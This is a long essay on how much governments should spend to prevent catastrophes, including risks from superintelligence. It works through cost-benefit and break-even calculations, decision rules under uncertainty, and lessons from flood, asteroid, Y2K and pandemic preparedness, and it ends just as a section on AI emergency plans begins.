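Some people who worry about extinction, known as longtermists, care mostly about the enormous number of people who might live in the future. If each of those possible lives counts, extinction is a far greater loss than 8 billion deaths. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley share the concern for future people but think the longtermist argument is the wrong one to put to governments. They argue that a government that accepted it would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject that.

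Suppose, for illustration, that 10 quadrillion people could live in the future. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would then save 10,000 lives on average, and a government that values each life at $10 million should pay $100 billion for that reduction. But nobody could tell whether a measure had reduced the risk by one in a trillion or not at all.

Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations don't matter. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% for the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. They define a global catastrophe as one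 that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of less than 9 billion. After allowing for people who will die of other causes first, they calculate that each American has about a 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade and argue that it would pass the usual test:

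1. The package reduces the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. This reduces each American's risk of death by 5/9 of that, or about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 lives on average in a population of 330 million.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

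Most of these choices are cautious. With values Shulman and Thornley think more realistic, $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are over twenty times the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so even a selfish public should want the package.

The first step is the weak one, because Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1 points only with a thought experiment. They ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This is far more optimistic than Jones's assumption. They expect 1.4% of a year's GDP to remove about 5% of the risk, while in Jones's baseline the same spending removes about 0.5%. Neither they nor Jones have measured the effect, and a tenfold difference is enough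 to decide whether a large programme passes.

Their package is also mostly about disease. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance out of an itemised total of about $320 billion. Most of the rest would go to pandemic protection, including vaccines, protective equipment and a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater. These measures could pay for themselves even without a global catastrophe. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so reducing the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. This is good evidence for preparing for pandemics but much weaker evidence for preparing for AI disasters, because no past AI disaster of that size provides a comparable figure.

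Cost-benefit analysis also doesn't justify every kind of preparation. Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges designed to help civilisation recover, which would shelter very few of the people who paid for them. Most of the benefit would go to later generations, so refuges do badly in an analysis that counts only people alive today. They think governments should fund refuges only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them. They also consider it too burdensome for a democracy to pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies.

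On cautious assumptions, a measure that cost $1 trillion and reduced the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone. It could still be worth funding if other countries shared the cost, since their citizens would be safer too.

### Working backwards to the break-even point

Nobody knows how likely the catastrophe is or how well a measure would work, so another approach is to work out what would have to be true for the measure to be worth its cost. A RAND report published in October 2025 explores this approach for preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks.

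The inequality from the case for preparing, *p* × *r* × *H* > *C*, can be rearranged for this purpose:

*p* × *r* > *C* ÷ *H*

The left-hand side is the reduction in the risk of death, in percentage points. For the United States, with 340 million people valued at $10 million each, *H* is $3.4 quadrillion. A programme costing $1 trillion therefore breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.03 percentage points. If it would remove a tenth of the risk, the risk must be at least about 0.3% for the programme to break even. The calculation is the same whether the measure prevents the catastrophe or helps people survive it.

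For a $10 billion programme of safety research, the required reduction in risk is a hundred times smaller, at about 0.0003 percentage points, or one chance in 340,000. The research is worth funding if it would remove a tenth of a risk above 0.003%, or a thousandth of a risk above 0.3%.

The assumptions behind *H* can shift these thresholds, but not by enough to alter whether most proposals are worthwhile. Delaying the benefit by ten years and discounting it by 7% a year nearly doubles the risk reduction needed to justify a programme. If a life is valued at $750,000, the $1 trillion programme would have to reduce the risk by about 0.4 points instead of 0.03. Counting lives in other countries would divide the threshold by more than twenty.

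Current public spending is far below any of these amounts. The US government's centre for assessing AI safety receives $10 million a year, about one eighth as much as its British counterpart, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, 2026). The US budget is about three cents per American. The centre would break even if a year's work reduced the risk of everyone dying by about one in 340 million. It may not achieve this. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. But it is hard to argue that a working version would cost too much.

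Break-even analysis leaves people to judge whether a programme could plausibly achieve the required reduction. This is hard when the reduction is as small as 0.0003 points, because almost any programme seems capable of it, even one that would have no effect or could increase the risk by speeding up dangerous research. The method is better at ruling out expensive measures against very unlikely dangers than at picking good measures from a list of cheap ones.

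### When nobody knows the probability

Economists often use "risk" for dangers whose probability people know, such as house fires, and "uncertainty" for dangers whose probability nobody knows, such as superintelligence. Some people think decisions under uncertainty call for a different rule than decisions under risk.

Cass Sunstein also objects that strict versions of the precautionary principle, which forbid any action that might cause serious harm, can forbid everything at once. Building superintelligence might kill people, and banning it might deprive sick people of cures, so the principle forbids both.

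In 2007 Sunstein proposed a narrower rule, the catastrophic harm precautionary principle. Under this rule, regulators should take special precautions against a catastrophic worst case even if they can't reliably estimate how likely it is. Among his reasons are that people tend to underrate the expected loss from very large harms, and that politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later. Regulators still have to consider what a precaution costs and what new dangers it creates, so the rule is closer to a correction for common mistakes in cost-benefit analysis than to a replacement for it.

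A more drastic rule for uncertainty is "maximin", which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. It needs no probabilities, but it can rule out a plan that would probably save everyone, even though it seems at first to favour doing something about superintelligence. If an emergency plan costs £1 billion and would save everyone in nine cases out of ten, the worst case is that everyone dies after the money has been spent. This is worse than everyone dying without spending it, so maximin rules out the plan. It would also rule out a ban that might be broken, but allow an extremely expensive measure that was certain to work. Since nobody can be certain that any measure against superintelligence would work, maximin is of little help in choosing between them.

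It is often more useful to check whether the uncertainty affects the decision than to argue about the probability. Suppose reasonable estimates of the risk run from 0.1% to 20%. A $10 billion programme that would remove a tenth of the risk is worth its cost anywhere in that range. A $1 trillion programme that would do the same is worth its cost at 1% but not at 0.1%, so the government still has to debate the probability.

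### Losses without limit

In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman presented what he called the dismal theorem, which seems to make even this kind of comparison impossible. Under certain conditions, the expected loss from a catastrophe is infinite, so no finite cost of avoiding it is too high.

A simplified example shows how an expected loss can be infinite. Suppose a disaster has a 1/2 chance of causing a loss of 2, a 1/4 chance of causing a loss of 4, a 1/8 chance of causing a loss of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, because 1/2 × 2 = 1 and 1/4 × 4 = 1, so the total grows without limit. If the probabilities were instead 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, the same losses would add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the total would never exceed 1. Whether the expected loss is finite depends on how fast the probabilities fall compared with how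 fast the losses grow.

A danger has a "fat tail" if the probability of outcomes falls slowly as they get more extreme. Weitzman argued that fat tails are hard to avoid when people have little experience of a danger, because they are then unsure even how wide the range of outcomes is. He got the infinite result by combining fat tails with a common assumption in economics, that a further loss hurts more the poorer people are, without limit as their consumption approaches zero.

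William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. If consumption near zero is infinitely bad, people should pay almost anything to avoid even an extremely small chance of it. He gave the example of a killer asteroid that might hit the Earth and would cost $10 trillion to deflect. Under the theorem's assumptions, people should pay that sum no matter how small the chance of impact. Nobody behaves like that, so Nordhaus thought something was wrong with the assumptions.

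Weitzman accepted that real losses have a limit. His more lasting point was that the value of preventing a catastrophe can depend heavily on the limit chosen, and the data offer little guidance in choosing it. In the calculations above, the value of a statistical life sets the limit. If a life is worth $10 million, the death of every American costs $3.4 quadrillion, and eliminating a small enough probability of it is worth very little. The dismal theorem therefore doesn't affect Jones's argument or Shulman and Thornley's, but it becomes a problem again for anyone who counts future generations without limit.

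Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky described it in 2007, and Nick Bostrom published a version in 2009 in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back much more money the next day. Pascal thinks this extremely unlikely, so the mugger keeps raising the promised reward until it outweighs Pascal's doubt and he hands over the wallet. If the wallet contains £10 and Pascal thinks the promise has a one in a trillion chance of being kept, a reward worth £20 trillion makes handing it over worth £20 on average.

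People often accuse those who worry about AI of letting enormous stakes outweigh a tiny probability. The accusation fails if the probability of catastrophe is 1% or 10%, since few people think it foolish to insure a house against a 1% chance of losing it. It does fit arguments that multiply a one in a trillion chance by quadrillions of future lives.

Pascal could refuse in several ways. He might hold that value has an upper limit, so no reward could be good enough. He might think promises become less believable at least as fast as the rewards grow. Or he might ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring chances below about 1 in 10,000, because that was roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on any given day, and such men didn't worry about it.

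Ignoring every risk below a threshold such as 1 in 10,000 gives odd results. About 41,000 people die on American roads each year, so the average American's chance of dying that way on any given day is roughly 1 in 3 million. Someone who applied the threshold each day would never fasten a seat belt, even though wearing one makes a real difference over a lifetime.

The result of applying a threshold also depends on how people divide up a decision. Shulman and Thornley think their $400 billion package has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is above Buffon's threshold. If the package were split into 400 equal projects of $1 billion, each would have only about a 1 in 400,000 chance. A government that applied the threshold to each project would reject all 400, even though it would have accepted the package as a whole.

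Others defend discounting small probabilities because they think the alternative is worse. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every theory of how to value gambles has at least one of three unwelcome features: it recommends giving up something excellent and certain for a minuscule chance of something enormously better, it permits passing up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or it ranks A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. Every solution to Pascal's mugging therefore has a drawback, and people who set a threshold have chosen which one to accept.

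The dispute matters less for public policy than it might seem, because even a government that ignored catastrophes less likely than 1 in 10,000 would have to take a 1% risk seriously. It should apply the threshold to the danger as a whole, though, because almost any single grant or regulation has only a very small chance of preventing a catastrophe.

### Several catastrophes at once

Work on the risk from superintelligence also competes for money with work on engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck's *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) showed that it can be a mistake to assess each danger separately and pay to avert every one that seems worth averting. Two catastrophes might each be worth averting alone, even though averting both is worse than averting only one.

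Suppose that society faces two equally bad catastrophes. To avert either one alone, it would be willing to give up 40% of its consumption for good, and the real cost is 30%. Each clearly passes. Martin and Pindyck compare the possible choices by a score, which under one standard assumption about how much people dislike being poorer is

(1 + total of *B*) ÷ (product of 1 + *K*)

For each catastrophe averted, *B* is the share that people would pay divided by the share they would keep, here 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.667. *K* is the same calculation for the cost, 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 0.429. The scores are:

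- averting neither: 1
- averting one: 1.667 ÷ 1.429 = 1.167
- averting both: 2.333 ÷ 2.041 = 1.143

Averting only one catastrophe is best, though averting both is better than doing nothing. Paying to avert the first leaves society poorer, so a further sacrifice hurts more. It also makes the future safer, so averting the second is less pressing. The most that people would pay to avert the second falls from 40% of what they have left to about 29%, which is less than the 30% it costs.

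The effect nearly disappears when the costs are small. If people would pay 0.4% to avert each of two catastrophes, and averting each costs 0.3%, averting both is clearly best. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about 0.14% of GDP a year, so a government could fund it without worrying much about which other catastrophes it was averting. A programme that took 15.8% of GDP would leave noticeably less for every other danger.

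Martin and Pindyck's main model also concerns catastrophes that leave people poorer, and extinction works differently. Suppose humanity faces two independent dangers, each with a 50% chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving both is 25%. Removing one danger raises it to 50%, a gain of 25 points, and removing the other then raises it to 100%, a gain of 50 points. Escaping one extinction is worth more if another doesn't follow. With risks of 10%, the gains are 9 and 10 points, so the effect is small, but it runs in the opposite direction. Paying for one measure still makes the next harder to afford, so either effect can be larger.

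### What changes at 10%, 1% and one in a million

The estimates of catastrophe from AI that researchers have published differ so much that the same measure can be a bargain to one person and a waste to another. For the United States, at $10 million a life and without discounting, the break-even points are:

| Chance that everyone dies | Value of removing all of it | Share of the risk that $1 trillion must remove | Share that $10 billion must remove |
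|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $340 trillion | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| 1% | $34 trillion | 3% | 0.03% |
| One in a million | $3.4 billion | more than all of it | more than all of it |

At a 10% risk, the value of the lives at stake comes to $340 trillion, or $1 million a person. Few people could pay that much, so what they can afford limits spending well before the benefits run out. In Jones's model, with its units matched, the best level of spending is still 15.8% of GDP a year, even under pessimistic assumptions about what money can do. Anyone who agrees that the risk is 10% but wants to spend nothing has to argue that the money would achieve nothing or make matters worse.

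If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, cheap programmes are still easily worth their cost, but the largest ones need evidence that they would reduce the risk enough. A trillion-dollar programme would have to remove 3% of the risk to justify its cost. Shulman and Thornley would expect a reduction that large, but it exceeds Jones's baseline. A better estimate of how well safety research or emergency planning works would be worth the most in this range.

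If the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, no programme costing $10 billion or more can pass a cost-benefit test, even if it removes the risk completely. People who believe the chance is this low are right to give superintelligence no special priority in the budget. But a $10 million centre would break even by removing 0.3% of the risk, so it would still be easy to justify funding a small group to watch for signs that the estimate was wrong.

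The probability matters even more for opposing superintelligence, because people could die during a ban whom superintelligence would have saved. In the earlier calculation, to be worthwhile, a ten-year delay had to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points if superintelligence would save a million lives a year, and by more than 7.5 points if it would prevent every death. At a 10% risk, a delay could be worthwhile in either case, though in the second it would have to remove more than three quarters of the risk. At 1%, it could be worthwhile only in the first case. At one in a million, it wouldn't be worthwhile in either case, since removing the whole risk would save 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people on average, and the delay would be worthwhile only if superintelligence saved fewer than 800 lives a year.

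## What past preparation for disasters achieved

Whether preparation is worth its cost depends heavily on *r*, the share of the harm it removes. Nobody has measured *r* for a catastrophe caused by AI, so the closest evidence comes from other disasters. Governments have prepared for floods, asteroids, software failures and pandemics, with results ranging from excellent to almost nothing.

### Floods, storms and earthquakes

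The most thorough figures concern hazards that strike somewhere every year. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020) covers $27 billion of American federal grants for work such as buying out houses on flood plains, fitting storm shutters and strengthening buildings. The institute estimates that these grants will eventually save $160 billion, or about $6 for every $1 spent. The return is about 7 to 1 for river floods, 5 to 1 for wind, and 3 to 1 for both earthquakes and wildfires. Modern building codes save about $11 for every $1 they cost, and add only about 1% to construction costs compared with 1990 standards.

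Most of these savings are forecasts. The researchers estimated the losses that each measure would avoid in future disasters and discounted them to their value today. For the federal grants, they used the government's cost of borrowing as the discount rate, according to *Mitigation Saves* (2019), an earlier fact sheet from the National Institute of Building Sciences. That rate is usually well below the 7% a year that federal budget rules have called for, which makes the estimated savings larger. Avoiding $100 of damage in fifty years is worth $37 today at 2% and $3.40 at 7%.

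The figure of $6 also depends partly on a judgement about what a life is worth. Grants for wind protection cost $13.6 billion, about half of the total, and 89% of their benefit comes from avoiding deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress. Their other benefits come to only about $8 billion, which is less than the grants cost. This doesn't count against storm shelters, which are built to save lives.

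Some of the sponsors also had a stake in the results. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves 2019 Report* (2019) lists among its past funders the federal disaster agency FEMA, which gave out many of the grants, and the council that writes the model building codes. An independent estimate is therefore useful.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, made one from recorded damage instead of forecasts. They compared federal spending, disaster damage and presidential votes across the 3,141 counties of the United States, using elections from 1988 to 2004. When preparedness spending rose by 1% over two four-year election cycles, damage in the next cycle was about 0.105% lower. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, and 1% of preparedness spending was $6.7 million, so each extra dollar saved

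(0.00105 × $47 billion) ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37

The benefit continues into later cycles, but it shrinks as equipment wears out, and money saved later is worth less than money saved now. Healy and Malhotra estimate a total benefit of about $15 for each dollar spent on preparation, allowing 6% a year for wear and 4% for interest.

They point out that this is an average. If governments fund the most urgent projects first, the next project will return less. The calculation also assumes that a percentage effect estimated across all counties holds in the few where most of the damage happens. Still, two teams using different methods both found benefits several times larger than the costs, which is strong evidence that preparing for frequent hazards is worth the cost.

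This evidence supports emergency plans less strongly. Healy and Malhotra looked separately at spending meant to improve disaster response, such as training for emergency workers, and found that the fall in damage came from other kinds of preparation. Training may save lives that don't show up in damage figures, so it could be worth more than this suggests. But the National Institute of Building Sciences also lists business continuity plans and warning systems among the measures whose returns it doesn't know, so the famous ratios apply much more to raised floors and stronger roofs than to plans.

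Even where preparation is worthwhile, governments may neglect it. Healy and Malhotra found that about $27,000 of disaster relief gained the president's party one extra vote, while preparedness spending gained it none. Voters responded only to relief paid directly to individuals, so a president gets more credit for compensating a farmer after a flood than for preventing the flood.

Later research gives a somewhat more hopeful picture of voters. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes a study in which people opposed preparedness spending mainly because they lacked information about its advantages, not because they had never lived through a disaster. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. These findings can be consistent with Healy and Malhotra's, since someone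 can favour spending on flood defences without thinking about it on election day.

### Asteroids

Planners can learn from a long record of floods. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten civilisation, yet preparation for one has gone well, so planning can succeed without experience of the disaster.

In 1998 the US Congress asked NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, which are big enough to do damage worldwide. Astronomers reached that target by about 2011 and found none on course to hit Earth in the next century. The survey reduced the estimated risk because most of it had come from not knowing where the asteroids were. If every large asteroid is equally likely to be the dangerous one, ruling out 90% of them removes 90% of the estimated risk.

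Smaller asteroids are harder to find. In 2005 Congress set a second target of finding 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but by 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half. In 2013 an object about 20 metres wide exploded without warning over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people.

NASA has also tested a way to deflect an asteroid. In September 2022 its DART spacecraft deliberately hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one and posed no danger to Earth. The mission cost about $325 million. NASA had defined success as changing the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit by at least 73 seconds. The impact shortened that time by about 33 minutes, largely because the rock thrown off pushed the asteroid in the same direction as the spacecraft had.

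A small push is enough to deflect an asteroid if it comes early. If we ignore orbital effects, changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second moves it about 3,200 kilometres in ten years, or half the radius of Earth, but only about 320 kilometres in one year. So the survey and the spacecraft depend on each other, and neither would help much against a large comet first seen a few months before impact.

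The warning system had its own test in 2025. A telescope in Chile had discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024, and astronomers thought it was between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. NASA's estimate of the chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032 passed 1% in January, triggering an international alert, and peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. Within a week, the estimate had fallen almost to zero.

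Astronomers would expect this rise and sudden fall in the odds from an asteroid that was going to miss. At first they knew only that it would pass somewhere within a strip of space much wider than Earth. If Earth lies inside a strip 100 times its own width, the chance of a hit is roughly 1%. Better observations might narrow the strip to 33 times Earth's width, raising the chance to 3%, and then narrow it further until Earth lies outside. The alert was not a mistake, since nobody could have known in January whether Earth would stay inside the strip.

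No one has yet had to deflect a dangerous asteroid, so there is no measured return to compare with the $6 for floods. But asteroid deflection is better supported than most plans for rare disasters, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead and NASA has changed the path of a real one.

### The year 2000 problem and the preparedness paradox

Many early programmers saved memory by storing only the last two digits of each year. By the 1990s, engineers feared that on 1 January computers would read the year 2000 as 1900, and that power stations, banks and aircraft might fail at the same time. Companies and governments spent years checking and repairing their software. The consultancy Gartner forecast a worldwide cost of $300 billion to $600 billion, and the US Commerce Department estimated about $100 billion for the United States.

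The Y2K bug caused very little disruption, and no country suffered the widespread breakdown that people had feared. But the faults that did appear show that the problem was real. A computer at a Sheffield hospital miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The US military briefly could not process data from some of its spy satellites.

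Critics argued, with good reason, that most of the money spent on repairs was wasted. Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent much less than the United States or Britain, and they also had few serious failures. If the repairs had prevented a disaster, the countries that made fewer of them should have suffered more.

Defenders replied that some of these countries relied less on computers, that foreign manufacturers had already corrected many of the products they used, and that starting late let them use cheaper tools and copy solutions others had found. These explanations are plausible, but nobody kept records that would show how much each one mattered, and companies had little reason to publicise minor failures. It seems most reasonable to conclude that repairing critical systems was worthwhile, but that repairs to many less important ones could have waited until they failed.

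The argument illustrates the "preparedness paradox": when preparation prevents a disaster, people see how little harm occurred and decide that the danger was never serious. Suppose someone thought before the date that the danger had an even chance of being real. If it was real, good repairs had a 90% chance of preventing a visible disaster, and if it wasn't, no disaster would have happened anyway. By Bayes' rule, seeing no disaster in a well-prepared country should lower that person's estimate only from 50% to

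(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

An uneventful day in an unprepared country is more informative. If such a country would have only a 20% chance of escaping a real danger, its escape should lower the estimated probability that the danger was real to about 17%. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether Italy and Russia were really unprepared.

The paradox also makes bad plans hard to discredit, because someone who sells a useless precaution can point to the absence of disaster just as confidently as someone who sells a good one. People can tell the two apart if they understand how the danger works. Chemists knew how certain gases destroy the ozone layer, so they could calculate what would have happened if countries had kept using them. That calculation, rather than an impression that things turned out well, shows that the ban worked. No comparable calculation exists for superintelligence,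 so if several quiet years followed a large safety programme, both its supporters and its critics would feel vindicated.

### Pandemic plans

In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on how well they could deal with outbreaks, ranked the United States first and Britain second. Both countries had plans and had recently rehearsed them.

Britain rehearsed for an influenza pandemic in October 2016, in Exercise Cygnus. Over three days, more than 950 people acted out the seventh week of an imagined pandemic that infected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The UK government's *Exercise Cygnus Report* concluded that the country's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals, care homes and services for handling the dead lacked the capacity to expand.

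Ministers set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board in March 2017 to fix the problems the exercise had found, but it soon ran short of staff and money, and it didn't meet between November 2018 and November 2019. The UK government's *About Exercise Cygnus* says that the government accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each. An official analysis published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) counted only eight lessons as fully addressed and six as partly addressed. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him.

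Heather Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found in her *Module 1 report* (2024) that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She explains that the government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. It paid too little attention to preventing the spread of a disease, and officials virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. None of the preparedness exercises had tried out mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

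Officials had rehearsed for a coronavirus before Covid-19, so preparing for the "wrong pandemic" was not their only mistake. In February 2016, Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease, that grew from three patients to 50 cases with about 650 contacts. The participants discussed quarantine and listed 12 actions, including a plan for expanding tests and a briefing on South Korea's response to its outbreak the year before. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone and didn't complete the briefing.

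South Korea had learned from an outbreak of the same disease in 2015, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. It then built up hospital isolation rooms and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. Taiwan had made similar preparations after the 2003 outbreak of SARS, another coronavirus disease. Both identified and isolated Covid-19 cases early in 2020, while Britain had to build mass testing from scratch. The comparison is imperfect because the countries differed in other ways, including how quickly they restricted travel. But South Korea didn't need to predict which virus would come next, because laboratories and isolation rooms help against many diseases.

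Recent experience can also mislead. Britain's previous pandemic, the swine flu of 2009, was mild, and much of the country's stockpile went unused. Hallett thinks this gave governments a false sense of security. Participants in Cygnus relied on their memories of swine flu instead of consulting the plans.

The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, came much closer to the real event. In August 2019, 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals responded to an imaginary strain of bird flu. In the scenario, 110 million Americans fell ill, 7.7 million were hospitalized and 586,000 died, according to Political Wire (2020), quoting the New York Times.

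Many of the weaknesses they found reappeared within months. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) records that the health department, which would lead the response, had no way to direct other federal departments. The department would also immediately need more than $10 billion that it didn't have. The country couldn't make enough masks, syringes or vaccines for itself, and imports would run short because other countries would want them too. The department finished the report in January 2020, when the virus was already spreading, so there was no time to build factories, whereas Britain had had more than three years to prepare since Cygnus.

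Rehearsal is a good way to discover weaknesses, but somebody then has to pay to fix them. Hallett believes better preparation would have cost far less than the pandemic did. Given the size of the losses, she is probably right, though she doesn't estimate how many deaths better preparation would have prevented.

### Whether preparedness scores predicted deaths

Covid-19 gave researchers an unusual chance to check preparedness scores against a real disaster in many countries at once. In an early test, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) found that neither of two leading scores correlated with how quickly countries detected the disease or how many people died. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published tests had similar results, and several found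 more deaths in countries with higher scores.

Timing explains part of this. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, tracked the major EU countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1). By the end of 2020 the correlation had disappeared, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that better-scoring countries tended to have lower death rates. The virus had reached several rich western European countries first, before anyone knew much about treating it, while much of eastern Europe had its worst waves later.

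Countries with good health systems record a larger share of their deaths and tend to have older populations, whom Covid-19 was more likely to kill. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* adjusts for both. Before these adjustments, reported deaths appeared slightly higher in better-prepared countries. Afterward, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with about 10% fewer deaths over the first 300 days, though the margin of error ranged from no effect to a reduction of nearly 20%.

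So preparedness probably helped, but much less than the rankings implied. Even Goldschmidt's later correlation of −0.55 would account for only about 30% of the variation in death rates (0.55² ≈ 0.3), and a correlation can't show that preparation caused the difference. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, July 2026) still described the differences between countries as incompletely explained. Scores that record whether a country has the institutions and capacities it should have can't show whether its leaders will use them in time.

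### Fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke has a harsher explanation for why some plans fail, which is that organisations use them to convince other people that a dangerous system is under control. In *Mission Improbable*, he calls such plans "fantasy documents" when they cover disasters that nobody has experience of. He studied the Exxon Valdez, a tanker that ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and found that the nearby town of Valdez had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. The oil industry did have spill plans, but they were so unrealistic that he classed them as fantasy documents.

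*Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* describes a calculation in the Alaskan plans for 4,000 barrels of oil. The planners assumed that skimmers would collect 1,000 barrels at sea and that crews would recover 1,500 of the 1,600 that reached the shore, or about 63% of the oil in total. Clarke would call even 20% a success, and says that nobody had ever managed it on open water. In the Gulf of Mexico spill of 2010, skimmers collected only about 3% of the oil, according to the US government's estimate, compared with the 25% the Alaskan planners had assumed.

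The planners had applied methods that work on small spills in sheltered water to huge spills at sea. Guillén (2001), in a review of the book, explains that electricity companies did the same with nuclear accidents. They knew how to restore power after a storm, so they based their plans for a reactor accident on their storm plans. The US Postal Service had a plan for delivering mail after a nuclear war. Clarke and Perrow found similar problems at the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, where the plans rested on little or no experience and helped justify the plant to the public.

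Clarke's theory allows for realistic plans against new dangers, and he describes disasters that realistic planning made less severe. NASA had never deflected an asteroid before DART, but it used that mission to test its central assumption. The oil companies never tested theirs under realistic conditions. A reader can check any emergency plan by asking which of its numbers anyone has achieved in practice.

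Reports written after a disaster can be fantasies too. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that officials often produce lists of lessons to prove that they have done something, whether or not anyone learns from them. The same can happen after an exercise. The government accepted all 22 recommendations from Cygnus, but the board that was supposed to carry them out stopped meeting.

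Guillén complains that Clarke never quite decides whether fantasy documents are merely useless or make disasters more likely by encouraging people to relax. Even useless ones take up money and attention that could have gone to something better.

### What a singularity has in common with these disasters

Four advantages helped past preparations succeed: people understood how the disaster would cause harm, they could rehearse a response, they had capacities that were useful in many emergencies, and funding continued. Few successful preparations had all four, but preparation for a singularity lacks some that money can't provide.

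General capacities are the easiest to provide. Spare hospital beds, manual controls for power stations and tested backups of important data would help in a disaster caused by AI, just as South Korea's laboratories helped against a virus that nobody had predicted. Such capacities can be built without forecasting what a superintelligence would do, but they are useful only if people are alive, organised and free to use them.

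Steady funding is possible but unlikely without a deliberate effort. The year 2000 problem's fixed deadline kept managers' attention until the work was finished. A singularity has no set date, so a government might have to fund preparations for decades, or might have only a year to prepare. Britain considered flu its greatest risk, yet it let its flu planning lapse within two years of a clear warning. A programme for a danger that many voters have never heard of would be even easier to cut.

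Governments can rehearse some parts of an AI emergency, such as deciding who has the authority to shut down a data centre and how to reach the people who run it. Confusion about authority was one of the first things Crimson Contagion exposed, which suggests that such rehearsals would be worthwhile. But unlike the DART team, which could practise on a real asteroid, nobody can practise on a superintelligence before one exists. Exercises have to use human players or weaker AI instead, so the results depend on what the organisers assume a superintelligence could do.

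The lack of a known mechanism is the most serious gap. Engineers know how wind tears off a roof, and astronomers know where an asteroid is going. Planners have similar knowledge of disasters in which AI helps to cause something familiar, such as a power cut or an epidemic, and the evidence from floods and pandemics is a reasonable guide to how much preparation for them could achieve. To plan for a superintelligence that escapes control, they would have to base their assumptions on cyberattacks or wars, much as the electricity companies based theirs on storms. The return of $6 for every $1 therefore cannot be used to estimate *r* in that case, and a detailed plan with confident figures for it would have most of the features of a fantasy document.

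## Whether an emergency plan could work against a superintelligence

Researchers and governments have begun to write emergency plans for AI, most of which deal with a loss of control. Opponents of the singularity think all of these plans would fail because a superintelligence would defeat any response. Whether they are right depends on what the plans require and how much time people would have to carry them out.

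### What AI emergency plans contain

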